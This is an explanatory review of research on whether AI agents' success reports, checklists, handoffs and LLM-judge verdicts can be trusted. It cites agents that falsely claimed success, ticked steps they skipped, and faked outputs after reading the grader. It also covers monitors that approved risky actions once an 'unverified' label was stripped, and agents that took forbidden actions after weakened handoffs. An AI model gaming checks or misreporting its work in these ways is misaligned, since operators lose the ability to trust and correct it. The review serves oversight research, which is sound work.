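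There is little sign so far that an easy exit leads agents to give up on work they could do. Gomez found no detectable drop in completed tasks, and Zhong and colleagues found a relatively small one. Matter's experiments included only one project that could be set up, and no agent reported a problem on it.

Agents may also report more honestly when they expect someone else to check their work. Advani suspects this happened in the telecom tasks, but he didn't test it by changing only the checking.

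It is fairly well established that clear instructions and a usable way to report failure can make agents admit failure more often, because several researchers have changed these conditions directly and seen false claims of success fall. The size of the effect is not well established, since it ranged from almost none to complete across models and harnesses, and the tasks were artificial. The shop can give its agent a "refund not completed" action alongside the one for issuing refunds, and tell it when to use that action. The shop would have to give the agent some test orders whose refunds can't go through to learn whether it follows that instruction.

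## Do checklists make a report more reliable?

A shop that can't rely on its agent's report of "All handled" might ask the agent to tick off a list of steps before reporting. A tick is evidence that a step was done only to the extent that the agent is less likely to tick a step it skipped. If the agent is just as likely to tick the step either way, the checklist only gives the shop more unsupported claims.

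A checklist can still remind the agent of a step it would otherwise have missed, so it can be useful even if it proves nothing. These two effects, reminding and proving, are easy to confuse because both make ticked lists more accurate.

### Prompting, recording and blocking

One of the shop's steps is to compare the customer's email address with the one on the order. The shop can build that step into a checklist in three ways.

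| Design | In the refund shop | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction to compare the addresses before sending the email | How often the agent compares them |
| Recording | A box to tick after comparing them | What the shop reads afterwards |
| Blocking | Software that won't send the email unless the addresses match | Whether the agent can go on without a match |

The formula for completion reports also works for a single step. Let *s* be the share of refunds in which the agent compares the addresses. Let *a* be the share of those refunds in which it ticks the box, and *f* the share of the other refunds in which it ticks the box. If *s* is 60% and the agent always ticks the box, then *a* and *f* are both 100%, and the chance that the agent compared the addresses is still 60% when the box is ticked.

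If a clearer instruction raises *s* to 80%, a ticked box is right 80% of the time. The agent compares the addresses more often, but the shop still can't tell the good refunds from the bad ones. If instead a program rejects nine out of ten false ticks, *f* falls to 10%. Even with *s* at 60%, an accepted tick then means a 94% chance that the agent compared the addresses.

### Checklists in surgery

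The best-known evidence for checklists comes from operating theatres. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied eight hospitals that introduced a 19-item list from the World Health Organization. At three points in each operation, the team confirmed items aloud, such as the patient's identity and the sponge count. The complication rate fell from 11.0% among 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced to 7.0% among 3,955 patients afterward, and the rate of deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

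The researchers tracked six safety measures separately, including antibiotics within an hour before the incision, rather than taking a completed checklist as proof that a team had done what was on it. Teams carried out all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 56.7% after. The checklist seems to have had a large effect by prompting teams to act, but teams that used it still left out at least one measure for over 40% of patients.

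The six measures can't fully explain the better outcomes. One hospital took all of them for 94% of patients in both periods, and its complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The hospitals also introduced team briefings, and three of them changed where they gave antibiotics. Haynes and colleagues compared two periods without a control group, so they couldn't separate these causes or rule out that teams did better because they knew about the study. However, complications fell whether or not a data collector was in the room.

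Surgical checklists made little measurable difference to patient outcomes in Ontario. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with about 106,000 afterwards. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. Yet the province's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010.

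Urbach and colleagues suggest that teams may not have followed the checklist properly. The province published each hospital's compliance rate but required no team training beforehand, so hospitals had a reason to complete the form even if nobody did the checks. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, discussed the results in an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

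Besides poor adherence, the Ontario result may reflect how few complications there were to prevent. About 61% of the operations were outpatient procedures, and even before the checklist was introduced, complications were much rarer than in the eight hospitals. In a response published by Longwoods, a group that included people who had helped introduce the checklist in Canada objected to the study's methods and conclusions.

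Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, video-recorded 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital, where a nurse ticks off checklist items on a computer. According to the computer records, 89% of items were completed, but the video showed that only 47% were.

Even if staff ticked every item they completed, only 53% of the ticked items (47 out of 89) had a matching check on the video. Staff must also have ticked at least 79% of the items that the video did not show being checked. A tick therefore multiplied the odds that the check had been done by less than 1.3, about the same as a "success" status from the personal-app agents.

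The gap overstates how much staff skipped, because the researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time. If a nurse silently read the patient's wristband, that check did not count. But some records were wrong by any standard. The team never held the final review in 9 of the 45 operations, but the records left it out in only about 3.

Observers have found similar problems at other hospitals. Colorado hospitals described the checklist as standard practice, but *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reported inconsistent use after 854 direct observations at ten hospitals. *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018) describes how a university hospital in Graz, Austria, sent independent observers into its operating theatres to watch teams use the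 list.

Surgical teams and language models skip steps for different reasons, so none of these rates can be applied to agents. But the Ontario and Copenhagen figures do show that checklist records can be nearly perfect when no one checks whether the ticked steps took place. The same check is missing when an agent marks its own list.

### Telling an agent how to work

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested whether agents follow instructions about procedure. In the main experiment, agents built on six models were told to check 50 files one at a time, but also had a tool that could process them all in one call. Shin compared what the agents wrote with the log of their tool calls.

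With the default prompt, no agent read the files individually in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to do so in all ten of its sessions but never did. Shin summarizes the default wording as "check these files", so it is unclear how plainly the prompt asked agents to read each file individually.

A more explicit prompt changed the behaviour of most models. When Shin added "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied in 90–100% of sessions. Llama 3.3 70B complied in 10%, and GPT-4o never complied. In a separate experiment, one mid-session correction got the agent to follow the procedure in all 30 cases.

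Adding a sentence to the prompt can therefore work very well on agents, but it can also have no effect, and an operator has to check the log to find out which happened. These results come from a single researcher using models that are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

The benefit of telling an agent to verify its work before finishing is less clear. Every agent in the browser study had this instruction, so there was no comparison group, and the developers in the UT Austin slides didn't test their verification pass on its own.

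There is indirect evidence that agents behave better when they can check their own work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data or analysing logs, some joined into chains of up to seven steps. Agents seldom took illegitimate shortcuts in short chains, but the rate rose sharply once a chain reached its fifth step. In all four types of task, that was the first step with a hidden test, so agents couldn't confirm the result themselves. Thaman attributes the rise to this, but the length of the chain could also explain it, and nobody has tested that step with the self-check restored.

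An agent can also say it has checked its work without having evidence for its answer. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to find an artwork on a published list. The page it fetched contained part of the introduction and no list entries. The agent wrote that the work was number 17 and that the article stated this directly. It also wrote, "I've got everything verified now". The benchmark gave it credit for the answer.

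### Records that agents write themselves

Shin also gave the agents four other procedures, and the results show what kind of instruction the agents tend to follow. The figures are averages across the six models.

| Instruction | Share of sessions in which agents followed it |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing it | 4% |
| Read three sources individually, then compare them | 20% |
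| Read a file, report the findings, then go on to the next | 63% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% |

Agents were most reliable when told to produce text and least reliable when told to do work they didn't have to mention in the final text. Shin attributes this to training that rewards detailed answers regardless of the order in which the work was done. That would explain the pattern, but the experiment didn't test it, because it compared instructions rather than ways of training. The tasks also differed in other respects.

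The 97% means that the agent wrote a reason alongside each decision. An agent can do that without giving the real reason, so the figure is weak evidence that the record is true. An operator who asked for both a masking step and a written log could easily receive a thorough log of an analysis that used unmasked data.

The jump from 0% to 63% is more promising. The agent had to read files one at a time in both cases, but to get 63% it also had to report on each file before opening the next. Five of the six models then complied at least half of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B never did. An agent can tick "file read" without opening the file, but to report what the file contains, it has to open it or make something up. The shop could similarly ask for the payment service's reference number instead of a tick next to "refund issued". The agent could still invent a number, but the shop could check it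 by looking it up.

Without the log, people had little success telling which agents had followed the procedure. Shin asked nine people to classify sessions from the agents' text alone, and the majority recognized none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. Raters who distrusted every session would also have scored zero, but these nine agreed little with one another (0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

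Shin also argues that no reader, human or machine, could ever recover what the agent did from the text, and cites a theorem from information theory. The theorem is correct, but it applies only to behaviour that leaves no trace in the text. If agents that skip files tend to write vaguer reports, a vague report is some evidence of skipped files, though its strength has to be measured.

Agents also forge records. In Thaman's benchmark, the most common group of exploits (31%) was faking progress through the required steps. Agents skipped a verification step, wrote a marker saying a step was complete, or invented the file the step should have produced.

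In one task, an agent built on DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a statistical model on it and evaluate the result. The agent read the code that would check its submission. That code checked that a report contained three scores and that a file for the trained model existed, but it never opened the file. The agent made up plausible scores and saved an empty file. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". The submission passed every visible check, and only a hidden recalculation revealed the fabrication.

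### Steps that an agent can't skip

The checker in that task was already a block, since the agent couldn't submit without satisfying it. It failed because an agent could satisfy it without training anything. A block that only tests whether a file exists can't confirm that the agent did the work that was supposed to produce the file.

Thaman then made four changes to the environment to make cheating harder. One was to verify each step, for instance by recalculating a result from the original data or requiring a log from a tool that the agent could run but not edit. The others were to give the agent access to fewer files, randomize some of the intermediate output, and protect the grading software.

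| Environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% |
| With step verification only | 4.4% |
| With one of the other three changes only | 3.8–5.2% |
| With all four changes | 0.8% |

Verifying steps removed about a third of the exploits, and roughly the same share had involved faked steps. These may be the same exploits, but the similar shares don't prove it. An agent can use many of the other exploits, such as copying answers from a file left in the workspace, without skipping a step that verification would catch.

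With all four changes, agents completed 82.8% of the tasks, compared with 83.2% before, a difference easily explained by chance. Surgical teams with a checklist did more of the required work, but their records were still unreliable. Thaman's agents completed no more work, but they left fewer false signs of having done it, which is the improvement an operator needs when reading a record afterwards.

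The exact percentages deserve some caution because the rates Thaman lists for individual models average about 4.6%, not 6.5%, and the newest model tested is Claude Opus 4.5. That model took no shortcuts on the standard tasks but took them in 1.2% of the harder versions. All the other models also took more shortcuts when the honest route was longer. A block therefore matters most on tasks where going around it would save the agent the most work.

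*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own code over many steps, gives an example of a more demanding block. The checking program ignores any finished program the agent left behind and rebuilds everything from the agent's source code. If the build fails, or if fewer tests run than expected, the agent gets no credit for the step. In one task, the agent writes a Lua interpreter, a program that runs code written in the Lua language. Some of the test programs are supposed to stop with an error, so an interpreter that runs all of them to the end fails. The developers also tested their checks with fake submissions to find gaps.

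Removing a shortcut is a weaker form of blocking, because it doesn't force the agent to do the required step. When Shin removed the batch tool, the share of sessions in which agents read the files individually rose from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini did so in every session, but Llama 3.3 70B did so in only 24%. The masking task never had a batch tool, and agents still skipped the masking in 96% of sessions. A harness could have enforced that step by giving the analysis tool only masked data.

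Some checklist steps are hard to enforce with software. Software can compare two email addresses, but it can't easily test whether an agent considered which of two orders the customer meant. For a step like that, the operator may only be able to prompt the agent to do it. The prompt is still worth including if it makes the agent do the step more often, as long as nobody treats a ticked box as confirmation that the step was done.

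### Telling the two effects apart

None of these studies measures both effects of one checklist on the same agent. An experiment could do so by assigning the same tasks at random to five versions of the set-up:

- The agent gets no list.
- It sees the list at the start but never ticks anything.
- It sees the list only after its tools have been switched off, and then ticks what it did.
- It sees the list at the start and ticks items as it goes.
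- It does the same, but a program accepts a tick only after testing the step.

A log outside the agent's control would show which steps took place. Neither of the first two versions involves ticks, so the difference between them is the prompting effect. In the third, the list arrives too late to change the work, so *a* and *f* show only how reliable the ticks are as a record. The last two versions differ only in the test, so comparing them would show how much the test lowers *f* and whether it also leads the agent to do more of the work.

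The tasks would have to include steps that the agent can't carry out. A good agent might complete 95% of the steps in an ordinary set of tasks, so 1,000 steps would include only 50 incomplete ones from which to estimate how often it ticks falsely. The shop could run a small version with test orders that have no email address. If the agent ticks "address compared with the order" on one of those, the shop knows without checking a log that the tick is false.

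## What does an acknowledgement or handoff prove?

Suppose the shop splits the refund job between two agents. One talks to the customer and asks the other, a payments agent, to issue the refund. The payments agent replies "Handled", and the first agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. This is a simple handshake, in which one party confirms to another that it has received, accepted or finished something. The first agent is relying on a completion report, just as the operator does.

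### Confirming each step

Network engineers faced this problem decades ago. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. Computer A reads the file from its disk, the network carries it in small packets, and computer B writes it to its own disk. Damage can occur at any point. The disk may return wrong data, a program may miscopy the data in memory, the network may lose or alter a packet, or either computer may crash halfway.

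If the network confirms that every packet arrived intact, that rules out only damage that happened on the network, so the copying program still needs its own check at the end. After B stores the file, it reads the file back from disk and computes a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. B sends this number to A, which counts the copy as successful only if the number matches the checksum of the original. The principle that confirming each step can't replace checking the final result is called the end-to-end argument.

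A case at MIT shows what can go wrong without the final check. Several local networks were connected by gateways, and programmers assumed that transmission was reliable because the system checked each packet on every hop from one gateway to the next. But nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory, and one faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million. Some operating system source files that repeatedly passed through it became corrupted, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

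Checks along the way still save work. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives whole only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), so a program that checked only at the end would have to send most files more than once. Saltzer and colleagues justify intermediate checks as a way to save time, and rely on the final check for correctness.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" explains why confirming that a message was delivered doesn't prove that the receiver acted on it. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned a confirmation for every message it delivered. Applications found little use for these confirmations, because the receiving computer could still fail before it acted on the message. The sender needs the receiving application itself to reply "I did it" or "I didn't".

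An "I did it" message from ordinary software can be good evidence, because a programmer can make the program send it only after the action succeeds. A language model can write the same words whether or not the action succeeded. A checksum of the stored file is harder to fake, since an agent that never stored the file would have to guess it, unless someone had already given it the checksum.

The argument also applies to the double refund. A network can discard a duplicate message that it created itself, but it treats a second request from the agent as a new message. Only the payment software can recognize that request as a repeat, for instance by matching the reference number on both requests.

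Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline because the right check depends on what counts as the endpoint. The customer cares whether the money reaches their bank account. The shop can't see that account, so the payment service's ledger may be the furthest point the shop can check.

### Four claims in one word

When the payments agent replies "Handled", it could mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

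| Claim | Evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It received the request | A delivery record from the messaging software | The agent never acts on the request |
| It understood the request | A restatement of the order number and amount that matches the original | The agent does something else |
| It attempted the refund | A log of its call to the payment service | The service rejects the refund |
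| It achieved the refund | One completed refund in the ledger, for the right order and amount | The bank returns the money later |

An agent can show that it understood a task by stating a sensible plan, but it may still not follow that plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents built on three models write a plan before starting work. The agents could see the plan throughout, but nothing forced them to follow it. A program then checked whether they had taken the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

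Agents followed the plan in 22–27% of runs on household tasks in a text simulation and in 12–25% of runs on software repairs. They followed longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but 5–21% of plans with six or seven.

Leaving the plan isn't always a failure, because an agent may find that a step is unnecessary. The test also agreed only modestly with two human raters on 100 household runs (0.31 and 0.34, where 1 is complete agreement), though the raters agreed with each other only about as much (0.35).

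The researchers also tried software that divided a plan into subgoals and handed them out in order. One model's success rate on the household tasks rose from 48% to 84% with this software, but it completed every step of its plan in only 37% of tasks, because it often ran out of its allotted actions. So a plan doesn't show what the agent finished, even when software enforces the order of the steps.

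### When "unverified" goes missing

A handoff is the message or record that one agent passes to another so the second can continue the work. In OverclaimBench, lead agents may have failed to mention skipped files because their subagents never told them. But a caveat can also be lost after an agent has written it down.

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studied this with monitors, language models that approve or refuse another agent's actions. Hu wrote 40 requests for risky actions that a monitor should refuse or pass to someone else unless authorization is confirmed. One was to issue a $480 refund described in a support ticket. Another 16 requests were harmless, such as adding a new employee to a shared calendar.

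Eleven monitors judged every action under four conditions. The note attached to the action could contain:

- no claim about authorization
- "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized"
- "this action is authorized"
- "VERIFIED: this action is authorized"

The table shows how often five of the monitors approved the risky actions. For the open-weight models, the figures are the average probability each model assigned to approval.

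| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

Without the marking, Llama's approval rate rose from 5% to 60%, and Qwen2.5-14B's from 9% to 98%. Both models approved the unmarked claim about as often as one marked verified, so they treated a missing warning as confirmation. Hu calls losing the marking "verification-status laundering".

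Qwen2.5-3B has a different weakness. It approved almost everything that came with a claim of authorization, even when the claim was marked unverified. Six of the 11 monitors approved the marked claims about 65% of the time or more, so their approvals changed less when the marking was lost.

The bare claim also leaves out who made it, which could explain part of the effect. But when Hu marked the claim only as "requester-reported", the monitor Qwen2.5-14B still approved 87% of the risky actions, compared with 16% in the same test when the claim included the word "UNVERIFIED".

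Hu also tested harmful requests from two existing benchmarks. An unsupported statement that a supervisor had authorized the action raised average approval from 16% to 30% on one and from 53% to about 74% on the other. This shows that monitors give weight to unsupported claims, but the tests isolate the effect of the marking less cleanly.

### How ordinary software removes the warning

The marking can disappear without an attacker. Hu had five models summarize marked notes and five compress them for an agent's memory, and two stronger models judged how much of the warning remained. Between 10% and 13% of the 60 summaries presented the authorization as fact, nearly all from the smallest model. One read, "Reset the CEO's password and send the new password, as per authorization." Memory compression did much worse, losing the warning in 36% to 90% of notes, depending on the model.

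Hu then joined a summarizer, a memory step and a monitor into one pipeline. Three different monitors approved 0–5% of the risky actions when the marking was intact, and 57–81% after the notes had passed through the pipeline.

With the original marking in place, the monitors also refused between 47% and 100% of the harmless requests, compared with none after the pipeline. The marking had made them more likely to refuse any request, without making them much better at telling risky requests from harmless ones.

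The missing marking may not explain the whole rise in approvals, because the pipeline also changed the length and tone of the notes. Of 15 risky-action notes that had lost the warning, 11 had also lost the claim of authorization, so the monitors that read those 11 weren't responding to a claim without its warning.

Hu tried several remedies, and none worked reliably across models.

| Remedy | Result |
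|---|---|
| Tell the monitor that only verified authorization counts | The effect disappeared for two of six monitors. It grew for another, and Llama began refusing many harmless requests with verified authorization |
| Ask for a summary that preserves the status of the claim | The effect disappeared for Llama and Mistral, but only shrank for the Qwen models |
| Use a better summarizer in the pipeline | The warning's wording survived in 98% of notes instead of 59%, but risky approvals fell only from 58% to 48% on one monitor and from 53% to 43% on another |
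| Add the marking back at the end of the note | On the 15 notes that had lost it, approval fell by 15–27 percentage points, to 41–69% |
| Put the status in a structured data field before summarizing | One summarizer preserved it in 10% of notes, another in 85–88% |

The better summarizer helped so little partly because of where it put the warning. It tended to state the authorization first and then add a separate sentence such as "Verification not available," so a monitor could easily miss which claim the warning qualified.

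Hu recommends storing the status outside the text, attached to the specific claim, and having the monitor read the status directly before approving anything. That would stop a summarizer from rewriting the status, but Hu didn't build or test such a system. The main experiment uses only 40 risky actions, all written by Hu, and most of the monitors are small, older models. Size and age can't fully explain the effect, though, since it was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

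### Warnings that no longer stop anything

A handoff can also pass on a warning but weaken it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewing agent finds that a document lacks the approval it needs before anyone can send it outside the company. The handoff describes the missing approval as a formality. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and tries to send the document anyway.

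The researchers gave 64 weakened handoffs to agents in two set-ups, and the agents chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of the 128 runs. They then added four items to the same handoffs: an instruction to stop, the condition still to meet, who could resolve it, and what the agent could do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell to 0%. It rose to 7% when the instruction to stop was left out, but leaving out any one of the other items made no difference to the actions.

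These rates depend partly on the design, because the agents were told to treat the handoff as authoritative and to let mere caveats pass. Prompting the agents to check for authorization also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6%, but it didn't fix the handoff. An operator who looked only at the agents' actions would have seen almost nothing wrong, but the next agent to read that handoff would get the same weak warning.

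Short summaries are especially likely to lose qualifications. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) scored how well handoffs preserved limits such as "for the coordinator only" and hedges such as "not confirmed", with 1 meaning word for word. The score was about 0.80 for handoffs of any length and 0.57 when summaries were limited to 25 words. The facts themselves were almost completely preserved.

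*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) attributes most of the loss along a chain of handoffs to agents summarizing earlier summaries. It reports that writing each summary from the original record removes that loss.

### True reports that mislead together

Several agents' reports can all be accurate and still mislead an operator about the state of a project. In the blog post *The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right*, a developer describes running eight agents in parallel, each converting a different code repository to the same file format. All eight accurately reported success, but none had updated the document that tracked the project, because each assumed that the others might be editing it. This left the document out of date, and no single report would have revealed that.

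This is one person's anecdote, so it can't show how common the problem is. But asking each agent for a more honest report wouldn't have been enough here, because no one was responsible for the claim that the whole project was up to date. The developer could have had one agent update the document after the others finished, and then compared the document with all eight repositories.

### What a useful handoff carries

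An agent that receives a handoff needs to know what the sender is claiming, who checked it and how, and which version of the records they used. In the refund shop, a handoff might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The refund of $60 for order 1182 is complete |
| Who checked | The shop's own software, not the payments agent |
| How | It looked up the refund's reference number in the payment service's ledger |
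| Which version | The ledger as of 14:05 on 3 March |

If nobody has checked the claim, the handoff should include a label saying so, because several of Hu's monitors treated silence as confirmation. If the next agent must wait for something, the handoff also needs a clear instruction to stop.

A handoff can have all its fields neatly filled in and still contain false information. Wang and colleagues gave agents a list of who was allowed to receive each piece of sensitive information. Agents with a correct list leaked none of it in 48 tests on each of two models, but those with a deliberately corrupted list leaked information in 44 of 48 tests.

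Digital signatures have a similar limit. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, had an agent turn a user's request into a list of requirements, which software then signed. The signature exposed any later change to the list. But when the researchers planted one misleading line before the signing, the share of runs ending in a decision that broke the user's requirements rose from 14.6% to 37.5% on one model and from 16.7% to 97.2% on another. In all the attacked runs that ended this way, the list was already wrong when the software signed it.

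*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a protocol that attaches evidence to each claim. A separate service records the agent's tool calls in a log that the agent can't edit. When the agent claims that tests passed, its message includes the relevant log entries. The receiving software labels the claim proven, unproven or failed, and never labels it proven on the agent's word alone.

Ghosh tested the protocol on 712 false messages. The receiver rejected 626, accepted 76 with an "unproven" label and accepted 10 as true. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test. The result covers only four types of claim and depends on the logging service being trustworthy.

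All 10 false messages that got through relied on outdated evidence. In each case, a set of tests had passed, a later code change made them fail, and the sender still cited the genuine log entry from the earlier pass. The refund shop faces the same risk from a late rejection. If the handoff gives the time of the check, the next agent can at least see that it may need to look at the ledger again.

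## Can a second model check the report?

The shop could give its agent's report to another language model and ask whether the refund went through. Researchers call this second model an LLM judge. A judge can read every run, which few operators have time to do, but two studies give very different impressions of how much it catches. In one, the best judge did only modestly better than guessing. In the other, a detector built on a newer model found 87% of the unfaithful claims in a set of real work reports.

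### Judges that did little better than guessing

Advani had five models judge 295 of the customer-service runs. Three were ordinary chat models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B), and two were reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini). For each run, the judge stated whether the agent had completed the user's task and how confident it was in that verdict.

He scored the judges by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the best judge, Sonnet 4.5, alongside GPT-4o.

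| What the judge received | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The full transcript | 0.576 | 0.488 |
| The transcript and a five-point checklist | 0.576 | 0.494 |
| The transcript and an instruction to go through it turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.458 |
| The transcript without any of the agent's messages | 0.605 | 0.545 |
| The transcript without the closing message | 0.640 | 0.521 |
| The transcript, the expected actions and the grading criteria | 0.632 | 0.529 |

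The last row is the most surprising because these judges had a list of the correct actions, which the agent never saw, and mostly only had to compare it with the agent's tool calls.

Advani concludes that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated the likelihood of failure 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs with wording such as "successfully" than for runs in which the agent admitted failure. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because an admission is a real sign of failure and a good judge should respond to it. Sonnet's better performance without the closing message is stronger evidence, but the improvement was small, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse without the message. Confident wording therefore explains only part of the problem.

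On the personal-app tasks, the best judge scored 0.54. This score is weak evidence of how well the judges work, because all 200 runs in the test had failed and differed only in whether the agent had written "success" or "fail". The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

### A simple text classifier

Advani also trained much simpler detectors. The basic version counts the words and pairs of words in the closing message and gives more weight to those that are rare across runs. It learns from labelled examples how strongly each word or pair indicates a false or a real success, and it never checks whether a refund exists.

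This detector scored 0.85 on tasks outside its training data. A version based on decision trees, which Advani used for most comparisons, and a neural network with 184 million parameters both scored 0.83. The decision-tree version takes about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds.

Advani then considered an operator who has time to review only the most suspicious 10% of runs. The operator would find 72% of the false successes with the decision-tree detector, compared with 13% with the best judge. Half of the runs the detector flagged would be false alarms.

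These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the detector and the judge had different test sets. If half of the flagged 10% are false successes, and these are 72% of the total, then about 7% of the detector's test runs were false successes (0.50 × 10% ÷ 0.72). The same calculation gives about 45% for the judge's test set. An operator who reviewed 10% of that set could find at most 22% of its false successes, even with a perfect judge.

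The detector was clearly better than the judge, but comparing 72% with 13% overstates the difference. A fairer comparison is between the flagged runs and each full test set. False successes were about seven times as common among the runs the detector flagged as in its full test set, but only 1.3 times as common among the runs the judge flagged as in its own.

There is also a risk that the detector merely learned the phrases Advani had used to label false successes, since it reads the same closing messages. He ran three controls:

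- He removed the 30 most influential words and phrases, and the score fell only from 0.940 to 0.939.
- He trained the detector on everything except the closing message, and it still scored 0.924.
- He trained another detector on the app tasks, where the labels come from a status field and the detector sees only the sequence of calls. It scored 0.95.

The controls make it unlikely that the detector only recognizes Advani's phrases, but they don't show that it recognizes false reports. The scores above 0.9 on customer-service runs appear to come from tests where the training and test data included the same tasks. Eight models attempted these tasks, so a detector could learn which ones agents usually fail. When he kept the tasks separate, the decision-tree version's score fell from 0.940 to 0.825. The app detector separates false successes from honest failures, which an operator can already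 do by reading the status field.

The detectors also transfer poorly between domains. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, they scored between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the basic version back to 0.83. The shop would therefore need its own known false successes, which it could get only by first checking refunds in some other way.

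### Checking one claim at a time

Yang and colleagues built a detector called FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra and judges individual claims instead of whole runs. It works as follows:

1. It receives the complete report and the transcript up to that point, but nothing that came later, such as a complaint from the user.
2. It picks out the claims that the records could confirm or contradict.
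3. It compares each claim with the records, looking for the four kinds of unfaithful claim from the researchers' earlier classification.
4. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, quotes the relevant evidence and gives a reason.

For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and transcripts and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The model could search the transcript but had no list of categories and no required format for its answer.

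The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 421 of 484 (87%) | 289 of 484 (60%) |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake | 42 of 1,872 (2%) | 78 of 1,872 (4%) |
| Flags that were correct | 91% | 79% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims.

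Most of FaithDetector's advantage comes from missing fewer unfaithful claims. The wording of the plain question may account for some of that. A model asked to find "any" unfaithful claims can stop after the most obvious ones, and the researchers counted every claim it didn't mention as unflagged. They acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the categories.

One of the claims that only FaithDetector caught was that a list had "infinite scroll", a design that loads more entries as the user scrolls. The code loaded more entries only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector was too strict about a claim that the researchers had accepted, that installing some packages had created a file. The researchers don give an example of the 63 unfaithful claims that FaithDetector missed, so it is unclear what kind it tends to miss.

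### Why the results differ

The two studies use different scores, but a rough conversion is possible. For a detector that answers only yes or no, AUROC is the average of the share of bad cases it flags and the share of good cases it lets through. By that calculation, the plain question scores 0.78 and FaithDetector 0.92.

| | Advani | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the agent complete the task? | Which claims are unfaithful? |
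| Judge | Five older models | GPT-6 Astra |
| Evidence | Transcript, in most conditions | Transcript |
| Source of the correct answer | A program that checks the final records | Researchers who read the transcript |
| AUROC | 0.64 at best | 0.78 (plain question), 0.92 (FaithDetector) |

Even the plain question did better than Advani's best judge, so FaithDetector's method can't be the only reason for the difference.

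Newer models probably explain part of it. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Opus scored between about 0.91 and 0.93 when judging web agents' runs. But those tasks differ from Advani's, and the scores aren't specifically for failures that an agent reported as successes.

A judge's accuracy also depends on how it works. According to *AgentHorizon* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged long computer-use runs with a balanced accuracy (the same average of two shares) of 68.6% when it answered a direct prompt and 80.9% when it ran in the Codex harness. Advani's judges had to reply with one line containing only a verdict and a confidence score, so the chat models had little room to work through the records first. The reasoning models could think before answering but still did no better.

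**Access to the transcript** doesn't explain the difference, since judges had it in both studies. It does matter in general, as *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) showed with a simulated support desk that handles refunds. Mohammadi made 300 copies of correct scripted runs and planted one fault in each. In 200 copies, the agent's final reply stayed the same. For example, the agent might refund the right amount without first checking whether the customer was eligible.

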